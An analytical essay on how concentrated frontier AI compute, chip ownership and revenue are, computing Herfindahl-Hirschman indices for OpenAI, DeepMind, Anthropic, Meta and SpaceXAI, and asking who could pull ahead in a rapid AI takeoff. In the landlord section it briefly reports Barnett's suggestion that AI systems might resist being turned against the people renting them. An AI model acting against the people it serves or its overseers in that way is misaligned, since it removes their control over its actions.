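The HHI for the five developers is about 2,219. Its numbers equivalent is 4.5, meaning that 4.5 equal-sized users would give the same index. The two largest users have 54 percent of the five developers' computing power, and the four largest have 90 percent. If SpaceXAI's figure is 635,000, the HHI is about 2,211.

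An antitrust agency would call a market with these shares highly concentrated under the 2023 thresholds. But five equal developers would have an HHI of 2,000, so 2,000 points of the index come from the number of developers in the table and only 219 from differences in their size.

The medians for the end of 2024 are about 386,000 H100e for OpenAI, 420,000 for DeepMind, 209,000 for Anthropic, 248,000 for Meta and 203,000 for SpaceXAI, which give an HHI of about 2,195. The index rose by only 24 points during 2025, although the five developers' combined compute grew more than fourfold, Anthropic overtook Meta for third place, and OpenAI seems to have passed DeepMind. The change of leader is uncertain because the researchers call their estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's fleet in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

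No newer estimates cover all five developers. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still dated its data on chip users to 9 September. Partial evidence suggests that the order has shifted again. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's older Memphis site, about 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would take Anthropic from 1.19 million to about 1.67 million H100e. Even after the rental, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million by the middle of the year, because SpaceX had built so much more in the meantime.

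Spending data suggest the same. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $6.8 billion spent in 2025. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. But spending overstates the growth in compute, because rental prices have risen and Anthropic has been buying in a hurry. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

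### The index barely moves, but the leader changes

DeepMind has the widest interval, from 1.008 to 2.549 million H100e. If the other four developers stay at their medians, the HHI is 2,219 both when DeepMind is at the bottom of its interval and when it is at its median. Between those two points the HHI dips slightly, to about 2,200 when DeepMind has 1.28 million H100e. At the top of the interval it reaches 2,449.

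Over the same range, DeepMind goes from third place, with 18 percent and barely ahead of Meta, to first place, with 36 percent and almost 50 percent more compute than OpenAI. The index happens to have the same value at 1.008 and 1.583 million, but it leaves out a large difference, since OpenAI has over 70 percent more compute than DeepMind in the first case and 10 percent more in the second.

If the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI in December 2025 is a little under 40 percent (calculated). OpenAI's median estimate is higher, but the gap is too small to establish which developer had more.

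Varying all five estimates at once changes the HHI more, though still modestly. If each developer can be anywhere within its interval, the HHI ranges from about 2,060 to about 2,810. In the highest case, DeepMind has 44 percent of the total because it is at the top of its range and the other four are at the bottom of theirs, which is very unlikely.

How one counts models that one company makes and another hosts matters about as much. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, which might add as much as 25 percent to OpenAI's compute. Counting all of it as OpenAI's raises the index to about 2,330. But OpenAI probably couldn't redirect those chips to research, which is a good reason to leave them out when asking who could pull ahead.

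Shares measured in H100e are also uncertain because the unit counts only theoretical arithmetic speed, and chips also need memory and fast connections. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compared the world's chips using an index of how many requests they could serve when running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Capacity on that index grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times in peak 8-bit operations. A Russian report on the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of this inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of peak operations. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore had about 2.7 times the agentic inference capacity of all other chips (calculated). OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia chips in 2025, while Anthropic relied heavily on Trainium2 and DeepMind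 on Google's own chips, so OpenAI's share would probably be larger if measured by agentic inference capacity. This adjustment is also uncertain, because in a test with one large model the newest Blackwell chip reached only about half the throughput that the index predicted.

### Five developers or the whole world

Most of the world's AI chips are used for something other than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, though some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100e were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The 20 million covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

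Against 16 million, OpenAI's share is 10.9 percent, DeepMind's 9.9, Anthropic's 7.4, Meta's 6.2 and SpaceXAI's 3.8. The squares add up to about 325. The general rule is that if a group of firms holds a fraction f of a larger total, its contribution to the HHI of that larger total is

f² × (HHI within the group).

If the total is 16 million, the five hold 38.3 percent of it, and 0.383² × 2,219 is about 325. If the total is 12 million, they hold 51 percent and the result is about 580. This is a little too high, because a longer installation time would also reduce the estimates of what Google and Meta had running. Adjusting for that gives a result closer to 490.

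These figures treat all other users as tiny, though some are large, including Meta's recommendation systems and whatever Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models. If all the remaining compute at 16 million belonged to sixteen users the size of SpaceXAI, the index would be about 560, still far below the 1,000 points at which the agencies start to call a market moderately concentrated.

The HHI is 2,219 if the denominator is the five developers' computing power, and a few hundred if it also includes the other 10 million H100e. Which figure is relevant to takeoff depends on what those other chips could do in the time available. Owning chips that rank advertisements doesn't make a company a frontier developer. If the question is which organisations could plausibly build the most capable model next year, the five (plus any missing rivals) are the better denominator, and the index indicates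 a fairly even race among a few developers.

The world total is better for two other questions, how far a leader could expand and how much computing power the rest of the world could use against it. OpenAI, with 11 percent of the world's compute, could in principle grow about ninefold without anyone making another chip, as long as it could outbid the others. A developer needs chips to run AI systems that do useful work, so its share of world compute roughly limits its share of that work, at least until its software becomes much more efficient than everyone else's.

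A third possible denominator is the compute that developers use only for research and training. It is probably the most relevant to who invents what, and the least well measured. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which leaves roughly 900,000 H100e for research. Google's accounts suggest that DeepMind used about a million H100e. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that DeepMind had more research compute than OpenAI that year, partly because Google makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The top three would be closer together on this measure than in the table.

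None of these choices affects the ratio between the leaders. Changing the denominator from 6 million to 16 million changes the HHI by a factor of nearly seven, but OpenAI's median remains 1.10 times DeepMind's.

### The Chinese developers

All five developers in the table are American companies, though DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI says its definition of a frontier developer includes the leading Chinese labs in principle, but that it started with American companies because it knows them better.

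Adding Chinese developers would lower the index. If, for illustration, five of them each used 200,000 H100e, the combined total would be 7.13 million and the HHI would fall from well above the agencies' 1,800 threshold to about 1,680. OpenAI would still lead DeepMind by 10 percent.

The real figures may be smaller. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and that its share is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a large Huawei-operated data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's newer Memphis site. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, so counting only the chips inside China would miss some of the chips they use.

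Leaving out other developers probably changes an index of compute by a few hundred points. The omission matters more when describing who is in the race, because a developer can come close to the frontier with a share of compute too small to affect the index much.

### Two leaders outgrowing the world

OpenAI and Anthropic together had between 15 and 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and the compute of each was growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of such growth with two leaders that start with a combined 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent in five (84 percent if compounded exactly).

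If the two leaders are equal, each starts with 10 percent, and together they contribute 10² + 10² = 200 points to the HHI. At 40 percent each, they contribute 3,200 points, so a fourfold increase in their share raises their contribution sixteenfold. If their combined share is 84 percent instead of 80, they contribute about 3,550 points.

The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. The values below assume two equal leaders that start with a combined 20 percent.

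| Leaders' growth per year | World growth per year | Combined share after five years | Leaders' contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 20% | 200 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 50% | 1,240 |
| 4× | 3× | 84% | 3,550 |
| 4× | 2.5× | reaches 100% after 3.4 years | impossible to sustain |

Recent data make the slower growth rate for the world look more realistic. Total capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the compute sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the leaders' growth continues, they will absorb the share of chips held by others sooner than in the illustration.

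The growth rates in the illustration probably won't hold for five years. Over that period the leaders' compute grows 1,024-fold while the world's grows 243-fold. Everyone else's compute therefore grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28 percent in the fifth. Google and Meta would have to accept that slowdown while their own AI businesses were growing. Once the leaders hold most of the world's compute, theirs can't grow faster than chip production. Epoch AI calculates that 4× annual growth from that point would require total investment in AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

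Financing has not stopped the buildout so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has since disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute, against about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only about $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months. The commitments suggest how much compute Anthropic expects to need and how vulnerable it would be if its revenue stopped growing.

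Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a faster change. He has said that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). In his account, the industry adds 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and the two companies take half of the additions by the end of 2027. New chips also do three to five times as much work per watt, so recent additions outweigh everything older. The last point is sound, but it only means that the two companies' share of all compute will quickly approach their share of new compute. If they start with less than half of the total, taking half of the additions can't give them a majority. For his forecast to hold, they would have to take well over half of the new capacity in 2028.

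If something like this happens and the two companies stay about equal, an HHI above 3,000 would reflect how far both are ahead of everyone else, rather than one company's lead over the other.

### Fleets and single training runs

All of these figures describe fleets, meaning every chip that a developer can use for any purpose. Public discussion more often concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a preprint that uses data from Epoch AI, puts the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so OpenAI's December 2025 fleet of 1.743 million H100e could perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ a second. At that peak speed, the whole fleet would do as much arithmetic as GPT-4.5's training in about 31 hours. No real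 run comes near peak speed or uses every site at once, but even at a third of the peak it would take about four days.

A developer's largest training run therefore uses a small part of its compute for the year. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. An HHI calculated from training runs can therefore differ considerably from one calculated from fleets, and the data on runs are much thinner. The largest known run is that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Its developer, SpaceXAI, has the smallest fleet of the five. Developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025, so larger runs may well have taken place.

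The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the standard example of strong results from little compute. Du puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much and Grok 4 about 150 times as much. If the three runs are treated as an industry, Grok 4 has 56.6 percent of the compute, GPT-4.5 has 43.0 percent and DeepSeek-V3 has 0.4 percent. Including DeepSeek-V3 lowers the HHI from 5,093 to 5,055 because it slightly reduces the other two shares, while its own squared share adds only 0.14 of a point.

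Yet in February 2025 DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, was only 5 points behind the best American model on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*, a survey of public reporting). A gap of that size means that users would prefer the American model in about 50.7 percent of comparisons (calculated). DeepSeek's share of compute would have been a very poor guide to its importance.

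The comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency because GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both came out after V3. A fairer match is Llama 3 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, 11 or 12 times as much as V3 used. That is still a large gap, but a tenth of the size of the gap in the first comparison. The comparison also relies on Arena votes, which measure what people like in fairly short conversations, where models are easier to match than on long and difficult tasks.

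### What DeepSeek's training cost covers

The cost of V3 attracted more attention than its compute. Du puts the cost at $5.4 million and that of GPT-4.5 at $340 million, 63 times as much. DeepSeek's technical report gave $5.576 million for V3, calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news stories presented the figure as the cost of developing the model, or even of catching up with OpenAI.

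SemiAnalysis argued in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent far more than the figure it gave, including well over $500 million on hardware over the company's history. The two claims are compatible, because DeepSeek gave the price of renting chips for one successful training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of building a company capable of that run.

The distinction between the cost of a training run and total research spending also applies to American developers. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, more than twenty times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's training run. Much of the early excitement about DeepSeek came from comparing the cost of its training run with OpenAI's research budget, which is not a like-for-like comparison.

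Du attributes the gap between the two runs to better design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Du finds no significant difference between Chinese and American developers in cost per operation, which makes cheap chips or electricity an unlikely explanation. By Du's figures, V3's run cost more per operation than GPT-4.5's. But Du goes too far in attributing the whole gap to design, because OpenAI chose to train a much larger model, which costs more even if both teams are equally skilled. Separating the effects of design and model size would require knowing how much compute each company needed to reach the same ability.

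### What a compute advantage has been worth since

The gap between American and Chinese models has neither closed nor grown very large. In March 2026 the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, according to Heffernan, which means that users would prefer it in about 56 percent of comparisons (calculated). Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap looks larger in some of the abilities that matter most to governments. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks.

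According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimates the actual lead at about six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have accused Chinese labs of doing this in violation of their terms of service, and Chinese officials have rejected the accusations against Moonshot as unfounded.

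The conversion is rough, and it compares whole countries, so it can't be applied directly to two developers in the table. If it is approximately right, though, a sixteenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about a year, and OpenAI's 10 percent advantage over DeepMind gives very little. A leader would need far more than its present share of compute to get years ahead by scale alone. It could also lengthen its lead without more compute by keeping its best model to itself, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. On these figures, that would restore about half of the leader's 13 months.

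## Who owns, rents and controls the chips

A developer that needs far more computing power can rarely build it all itself. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which mainly rents out AI chips, provide most of OpenAI's compute. Amazon and Google provided most of Anthropic's in 2025. If shares are calculated from ownership instead of use, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no share, and the HHI changes even though the same companies are using the same chips.

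### The index by owner

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table uses that estimate and Epoch AI's figures for the smaller owners. The estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which uses the same data. The shares and their squares are calculated from rounded numbers and a world total of 20 million H100e.

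| Owner | H100e owned, end of 2025 (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.3 | 21.5% | between 0 and about 90 |
| Total | 20.0 | 100% | 1,270 to 1,360 |

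The last row is a range because nobody has a full list of the remaining owners. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. If none of the remaining owners has more than CoreWeave, they can add at most about 90 points, as much as five more companies of its size would. The ownership HHI is therefore about 1,300, equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners. An antitrust agency would call that moderately concentrated.

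Chinese companies are a possible exception. Epoch AI groups them together and estimates that they owned just over 5 percent of the total. Counting them as a single owner adds about 25 points to the index. Smugglers may have brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At the top of that range, the group would hold about 13 percent and the index would be about 1,440. That figure would be right only if someone in China could direct all of those chips together.

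Ownership is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership is also more concentrated than use, which has an HHI of only a few hundred points when measured across all the chips running worldwide. Use is more spread out because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each divide their chips among many customers and internal projects. The owners depend on suppliers that are far more concentrated still, and the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips has an HHI of 10,000.

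Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, not the customer, but other parties can also have claims on the chips or data centres. Outside investors own part of some data centres, including SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, and lenders may hold a company's chips as collateral. A creditor is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it might seize a data centre if the owner stopped paying.

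### Anthropic rents a rival's data centre

Under a May 2026 lease, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two Memphis sites, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100e when it reported the deal. SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic, so the lease moved computing power from one frontier developer to another without changing who owned it.

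To see the effect on the index, let a company with share a take over a share t from a company with share b. The HHI changes by

(a + t)² + (b − t)² − a² − b² = 2t(a − b + t).

At the end of 2025, Anthropic used 19.4 percent of the five developers' compute and SpaceXAI used 10.0 percent. Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e are 4.9 percent of the total. Shifting their use from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the five-developer HHI by 2 × 4.9 × (19.4 − 10.0 + 4.9), or about 140 points, from 2,219 to about 2,360. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 280,000 H100e, the increase is closer to 130 points. The ownership index stays the same.

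If this lease had been a merger in a market with these shares, it would have met the agencies' 2023 test for presumed harm. But a lease transfers only the use of some chips, and SpaceXAI is still a competitor. The comparison mainly shows that ordinary commercial deals can now move this index as much as a merger.

The lease made the use of chips more concentrated among developers, but it probably made Anthropic less dependent on any one landlord. Hirschman originally asked how much one party depends on each of its partners, and the same arithmetic works for a tenant and its landlords. If Amazon supplied 700,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Google supplied the rest, the HHI of Anthropic's suppliers was about 5,160. Adding 300,000 H100e from SpaceX lowers it to about 3,700. The split is only an illustration, and Amazon's figure is the top of Epoch AI's range for two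 large Amazon sites.

It is hard to say who uses some chips, such as those on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue until April 2026 and, according to Epoch AI, has received none since a renegotiation that month. Counting those chips as OpenAI's raises the five-developer HHI to about 2,330, while counting them as Microsoft's, with Microsoft as a sixth user, lowers it to about 1,980. The lower figure seems a better measure of control because Microsoft decides what runs on the chips. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Anthropic's models on other companies' cloud services as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue.

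### Could a landlord take the chips back?

The use index measures how concentrated chips are under current leases, and the ownership index measures how concentrated they would be if those leases ended. A takeoff would start with chips distributed as they are in the use index. Whether that distribution lasted would depend on what chip owners did once they noticed that a renter was pulling ahead.

In *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, Matthew Barnett argued that model development was clearly becoming concentrated and AI service provision was probably consolidating, but that control was still spread among many users. A commenter disagreed, replying that the three "form a dependency chain" in which control follows from the other two, so control would be widely spread if both development and provision were.

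The commenter's position supports using the ownership index for chips, because the owner would control them in a crisis, while Barnett's supports the use index. He compared a customer of an AI provider to someone with a bank account. The bank holds the money, but it can't keep it without breaking the law and losing its other customers. He added that the AI systems might resist being turned against the people renting them.

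SpaceX's leases indicate how much income it would give up by taking its chips back. Besides the $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic, SpaceX has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, and a smaller number to a developer called Reflection AI for $150 million a month. The three leases total about $28 billion a year. Google's rent is about $4.50 an hour for each H100e, around three times what multi-year contracts cost in August 2025. Taking the chips back would make commercial sense only if SpaceX could earn more than the rent by using them itself, after paying any damages and accounting for the customers it would lose.

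A company that rents out chips normally has a strong reason to honour its leases, but that reason would weaken in a takeoff if the company had its own AI laboratory. Courts might not help in time, because a lawsuit can take years and Yudkowsky imagined a takeoff lasting weeks. The terms on which the company can end a lease, and the notice it must give, would matter much more in a takeoff that lasted a year than in one that lasted a month.

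A company that stops renting chips to an AI developer gets the chips back, but it still needs a model and researchers good enough to use them. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing power and don't develop frontier models. Epoch AI considers the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon much less advanced than those inside Google and Meta. Meta has a strong laboratory but no cloud business, so it has few customers to cut off. That leaves Google and SpaceX with the most to gain from taking back chips they rent out.

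Google's position is the stronger of the two. DeepMind used a little under half of Google's running chips at the end of 2025. If Google had given DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have had nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI, and the five-developer HHI would have been about 2,760 (calculated), or higher after counting Anthropic's loss of the chips it rents from Google. Google could do this in an emergency but would otherwise be very reluctant, because it would have to shut down its cloud customers' AI services and the systems behind search and advertising, which pay for the chips.

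Landlords are also subject to governments. Barnett acknowledged that a government could nationalise AI, in which case it might have had the real control all along. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, so those two governments matter most. If Washington could direct the chips of the five largest American owners, that block alone would add 71², or about 5,000 points, to an index of controllers. Barnett would say that this reveals a mistake about who was in control and leaves his distinctions intact. That defence is fair, but it implies that nobody can be sure of the degree of control until someone tries to use it.

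The use index is the better starting point for a takeoff of a few weeks, with an allowance for chips that Google or a government might seize. The ownership index becomes more informative as the takeoff gets slower, because over several years leases expire, new chips go to whoever can pay for them, and owners have more opportunities to favour their own laboratories.

### When rivals own parts of each other

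Companies can also influence one another through shareholdings. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of public reports about such ties. Its examples include Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, beginning with $1.25 billion for a minority stake, and Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Google also owns part of Anthropic, but the ordinary HHI treats the two as entirely separate competitors.

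In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a modified HHI that takes partial ownership into account. It extends Cournot's model. Suppose company A owns a fraction β of its rival B but has no say in B's decisions. When A produces one more unit, it lowers the price that B receives as well as its own, and A now bears part of B's loss. A's margin therefore rises from s_A/ε to (s_A + β s_B)/ε. Weighting the two margins by market share, as before, gives an industry average of

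(s_A² + s_B² + β s_A s_B)/ε.

A's stake in B adds β × s_A × s_B to the index. If A also controls B, the addition rises to (β + 1/β) × s_A × s_B. This is because A receives all of its own profit but only a fraction β of B's, so when it runs B, it gives each dollar of its own profit 1/β times as much weight as a dollar of B's.

The general formula covers any number of companies and shareholders:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ).

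Here βᵢₖ is the share of company k's profit that goes to shareholder i, and γᵢⱼ is how much control shareholder i has over company j. When j and k are the same company, the fraction equals 1, and those terms add up to the ordinary HHI. The other terms measure how much those who control one company profit from another. An example with two rivals, each with half the market, shows how the result depends on control.

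| Arrangement | Added to the HHI | Modified HHI |
|---|---|---|
| No shareholding | 0 | 5,000 |
| A owns 20% of B, without control | 500 | 5,500 |
| A and B merge | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| A owns 20% of B and controls it | 13,000 | 18,000 |

In the last case, the index exceeds its usual maximum of 10,000. A would gain the full benefit of holding back B's output but bear only a fifth of the cost to B, so it has a stronger reason to restrict B's output than if it owned B outright.

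Google's stake in Anthropic is the clearest case of one frontier developer owning part of another. As an illustration using shares of compute, each 10 percent of Anthropic that Google owned without control would add 0.1 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 50 points, to the five-developer index. A merger of the two would add about 1,000. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic would add nothing, because the formula counts only ownership between competitors, and these two investors are suppliers to the developers they partly own and are not among the five.

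The main criticism of the modified HHI is that nobody observes the control weights γ. Researchers often assume that control is proportional to shareholding. Under that assumption, if A owns 20 percent of B and thousands of small investors own the rest, the formula treats A as having complete control of B, and the index in the example is 18,000. If a single investor owns the other 80 percent, the index is about 6,200. Real influence depends on board seats, voting agreements and whether the founders listen to investors.

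Economists have also disputed the use of the index to explain prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that airline fares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline case in 2022 and attributed the correlation between the index and fares to the market shares in the formula, not to ownership or control. O'Brien himself warned in 2017, with Keith Waehrer, that regressions of prices on the index are unreliable because changes in cost and demand affect both prices and market shares.

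Another problem with applying the modified HHI to a takeoff is that it models companies holding back output to keep prices up. An investor in a race for better models may care more about access to the winner's technology. According to a press account that Cen and colleagues quote, Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, although the partnership is no longer exclusive. If OpenAI pulled ahead, that access could matter much more than Microsoft's share of the profits, but the modified HHI does not include it.

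### Counting links

Cen and colleagues also calculated HHIs for the network of companies in their data. They searched Google month by month for news of deals involving 36 model developers, then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 of the relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Four of the others had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

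A link in this network is one type of relationship between two companies in one month, such as an investment or a supply agreement. A company's share is its fraction of all the links. The resulting HHI is 0.054 for computing and hardware (540 on the usual scale) and 0.036 for models (360). The numbers equivalents are about 18 and 28. Neither sector would count as even moderately concentrated by the agencies' standards. Ownership of the chips is more concentrated, with an HHI of about 1,300.

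The difference comes from what the researchers count. Anthropic's lease of 300,000 H100e counts as one supply link in the month of the deal, the same as a start-up's contract for a few servers. An arrangement can count six times if the press reports it as current in six different months. Companies that announce many small partnerships therefore gain share over those that sign a few enormous contracts. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that revenue shares would probably show higher concentration.

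They are less careful when they interpret the index for models. They note that 28 is lower than 36, the number of developers they started with, and take this as a sign of both high concentration and good coverage. But they searched specifically for news about those 36 companies, which inflates the companies' share of the links, so some of the measured concentration comes from the search method.

The paper also concludes that concentration has been rising since late 2022, partly because three of its measures trend upward. Two of these support the conclusion: the share of links held by the top 10 percent of companies, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. The third, the numbers equivalent, rises when the HHI falls, so its upward trend indicates falling concentration. The measures can move in opposite directions when many small companies join a network. Suppose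 two companies have 50 links each, and then 100 newcomers arrive with one link each. The HHI falls from 5,000 to about 1,275, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.48, even though the original two companies are no closer to dominating the network. A similar influx of small companies is the most likely explanation for the trend in the real data.

The data are more useful for tracing who depends on whom. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, so either American company could cut off its access. An index of shares in development or chip ownership would not show that dependence, which is close to what Hirschman wanted to measure.

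## Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Market shares are usually calculated from sales. Of the five developers compared on computing power, only OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies whose main business is selling AI. The other three belong to parent companies that earn most of their money in other ways, so a revenue index for frontier AI starts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

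Both companies usually announce their revenue as an annualized run rate, typically one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Critics sometimes call the measure imprecise or misleading, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). A fast-growing company's run rate is far above its revenue for the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was about $4.6 billion.

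OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold during 2025, from about $1 billion, and more than tripled to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and $65 billion at the end of July. The latest figure for Anthropic is $81 billion on 31 October, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The latest for OpenAI is about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

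The shares and index values below are calculated from these run rates and an August estimate of $40 billion for OpenAI.

| Period | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 7,550 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 9 | 69% | 5,720 |
| Summer 2026 | 40 | 65 | 38% | 5,280 |
| Autumn 2026 | 50 | 81 | 38% | 5,280 |

If two firms' shares differ by g percentage points, the shares are 50 + g/2 and 50 − g/2, and the index is

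HHI = 5,000 + g²/2.

The index is the same whichever firm is ahead, because g is squared. A two-firm index can't fall below 5,000, which is nearly three times the agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market, so only the amount above 5,000 depends on these two companies' revenues.

Between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026, OpenAI's revenue went from more than twice Anthropic's to less than two-thirds of it, while the index fell by 440 points. A monthly series would have fallen to 5,000 when the two companies' revenues were equal and then started to rise. It would have done the same if Anthropic had caught up and then fallen behind again, because the index does not depend on which company is ahead.

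Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2025 that overtaking OpenAI within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". According to reported figures, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue less than eight months later.

### An error of $20 billion

In late September 2026, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the figure to $50 billion on 8 October. The earlier figure was higher because OpenAI's investors had added sales made through cloud companies to its revenue, to compare it with Anthropic, which counts such sales. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, this gave them an estimate of $40 billion for August. The correction did not reflect any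 loss of customers.

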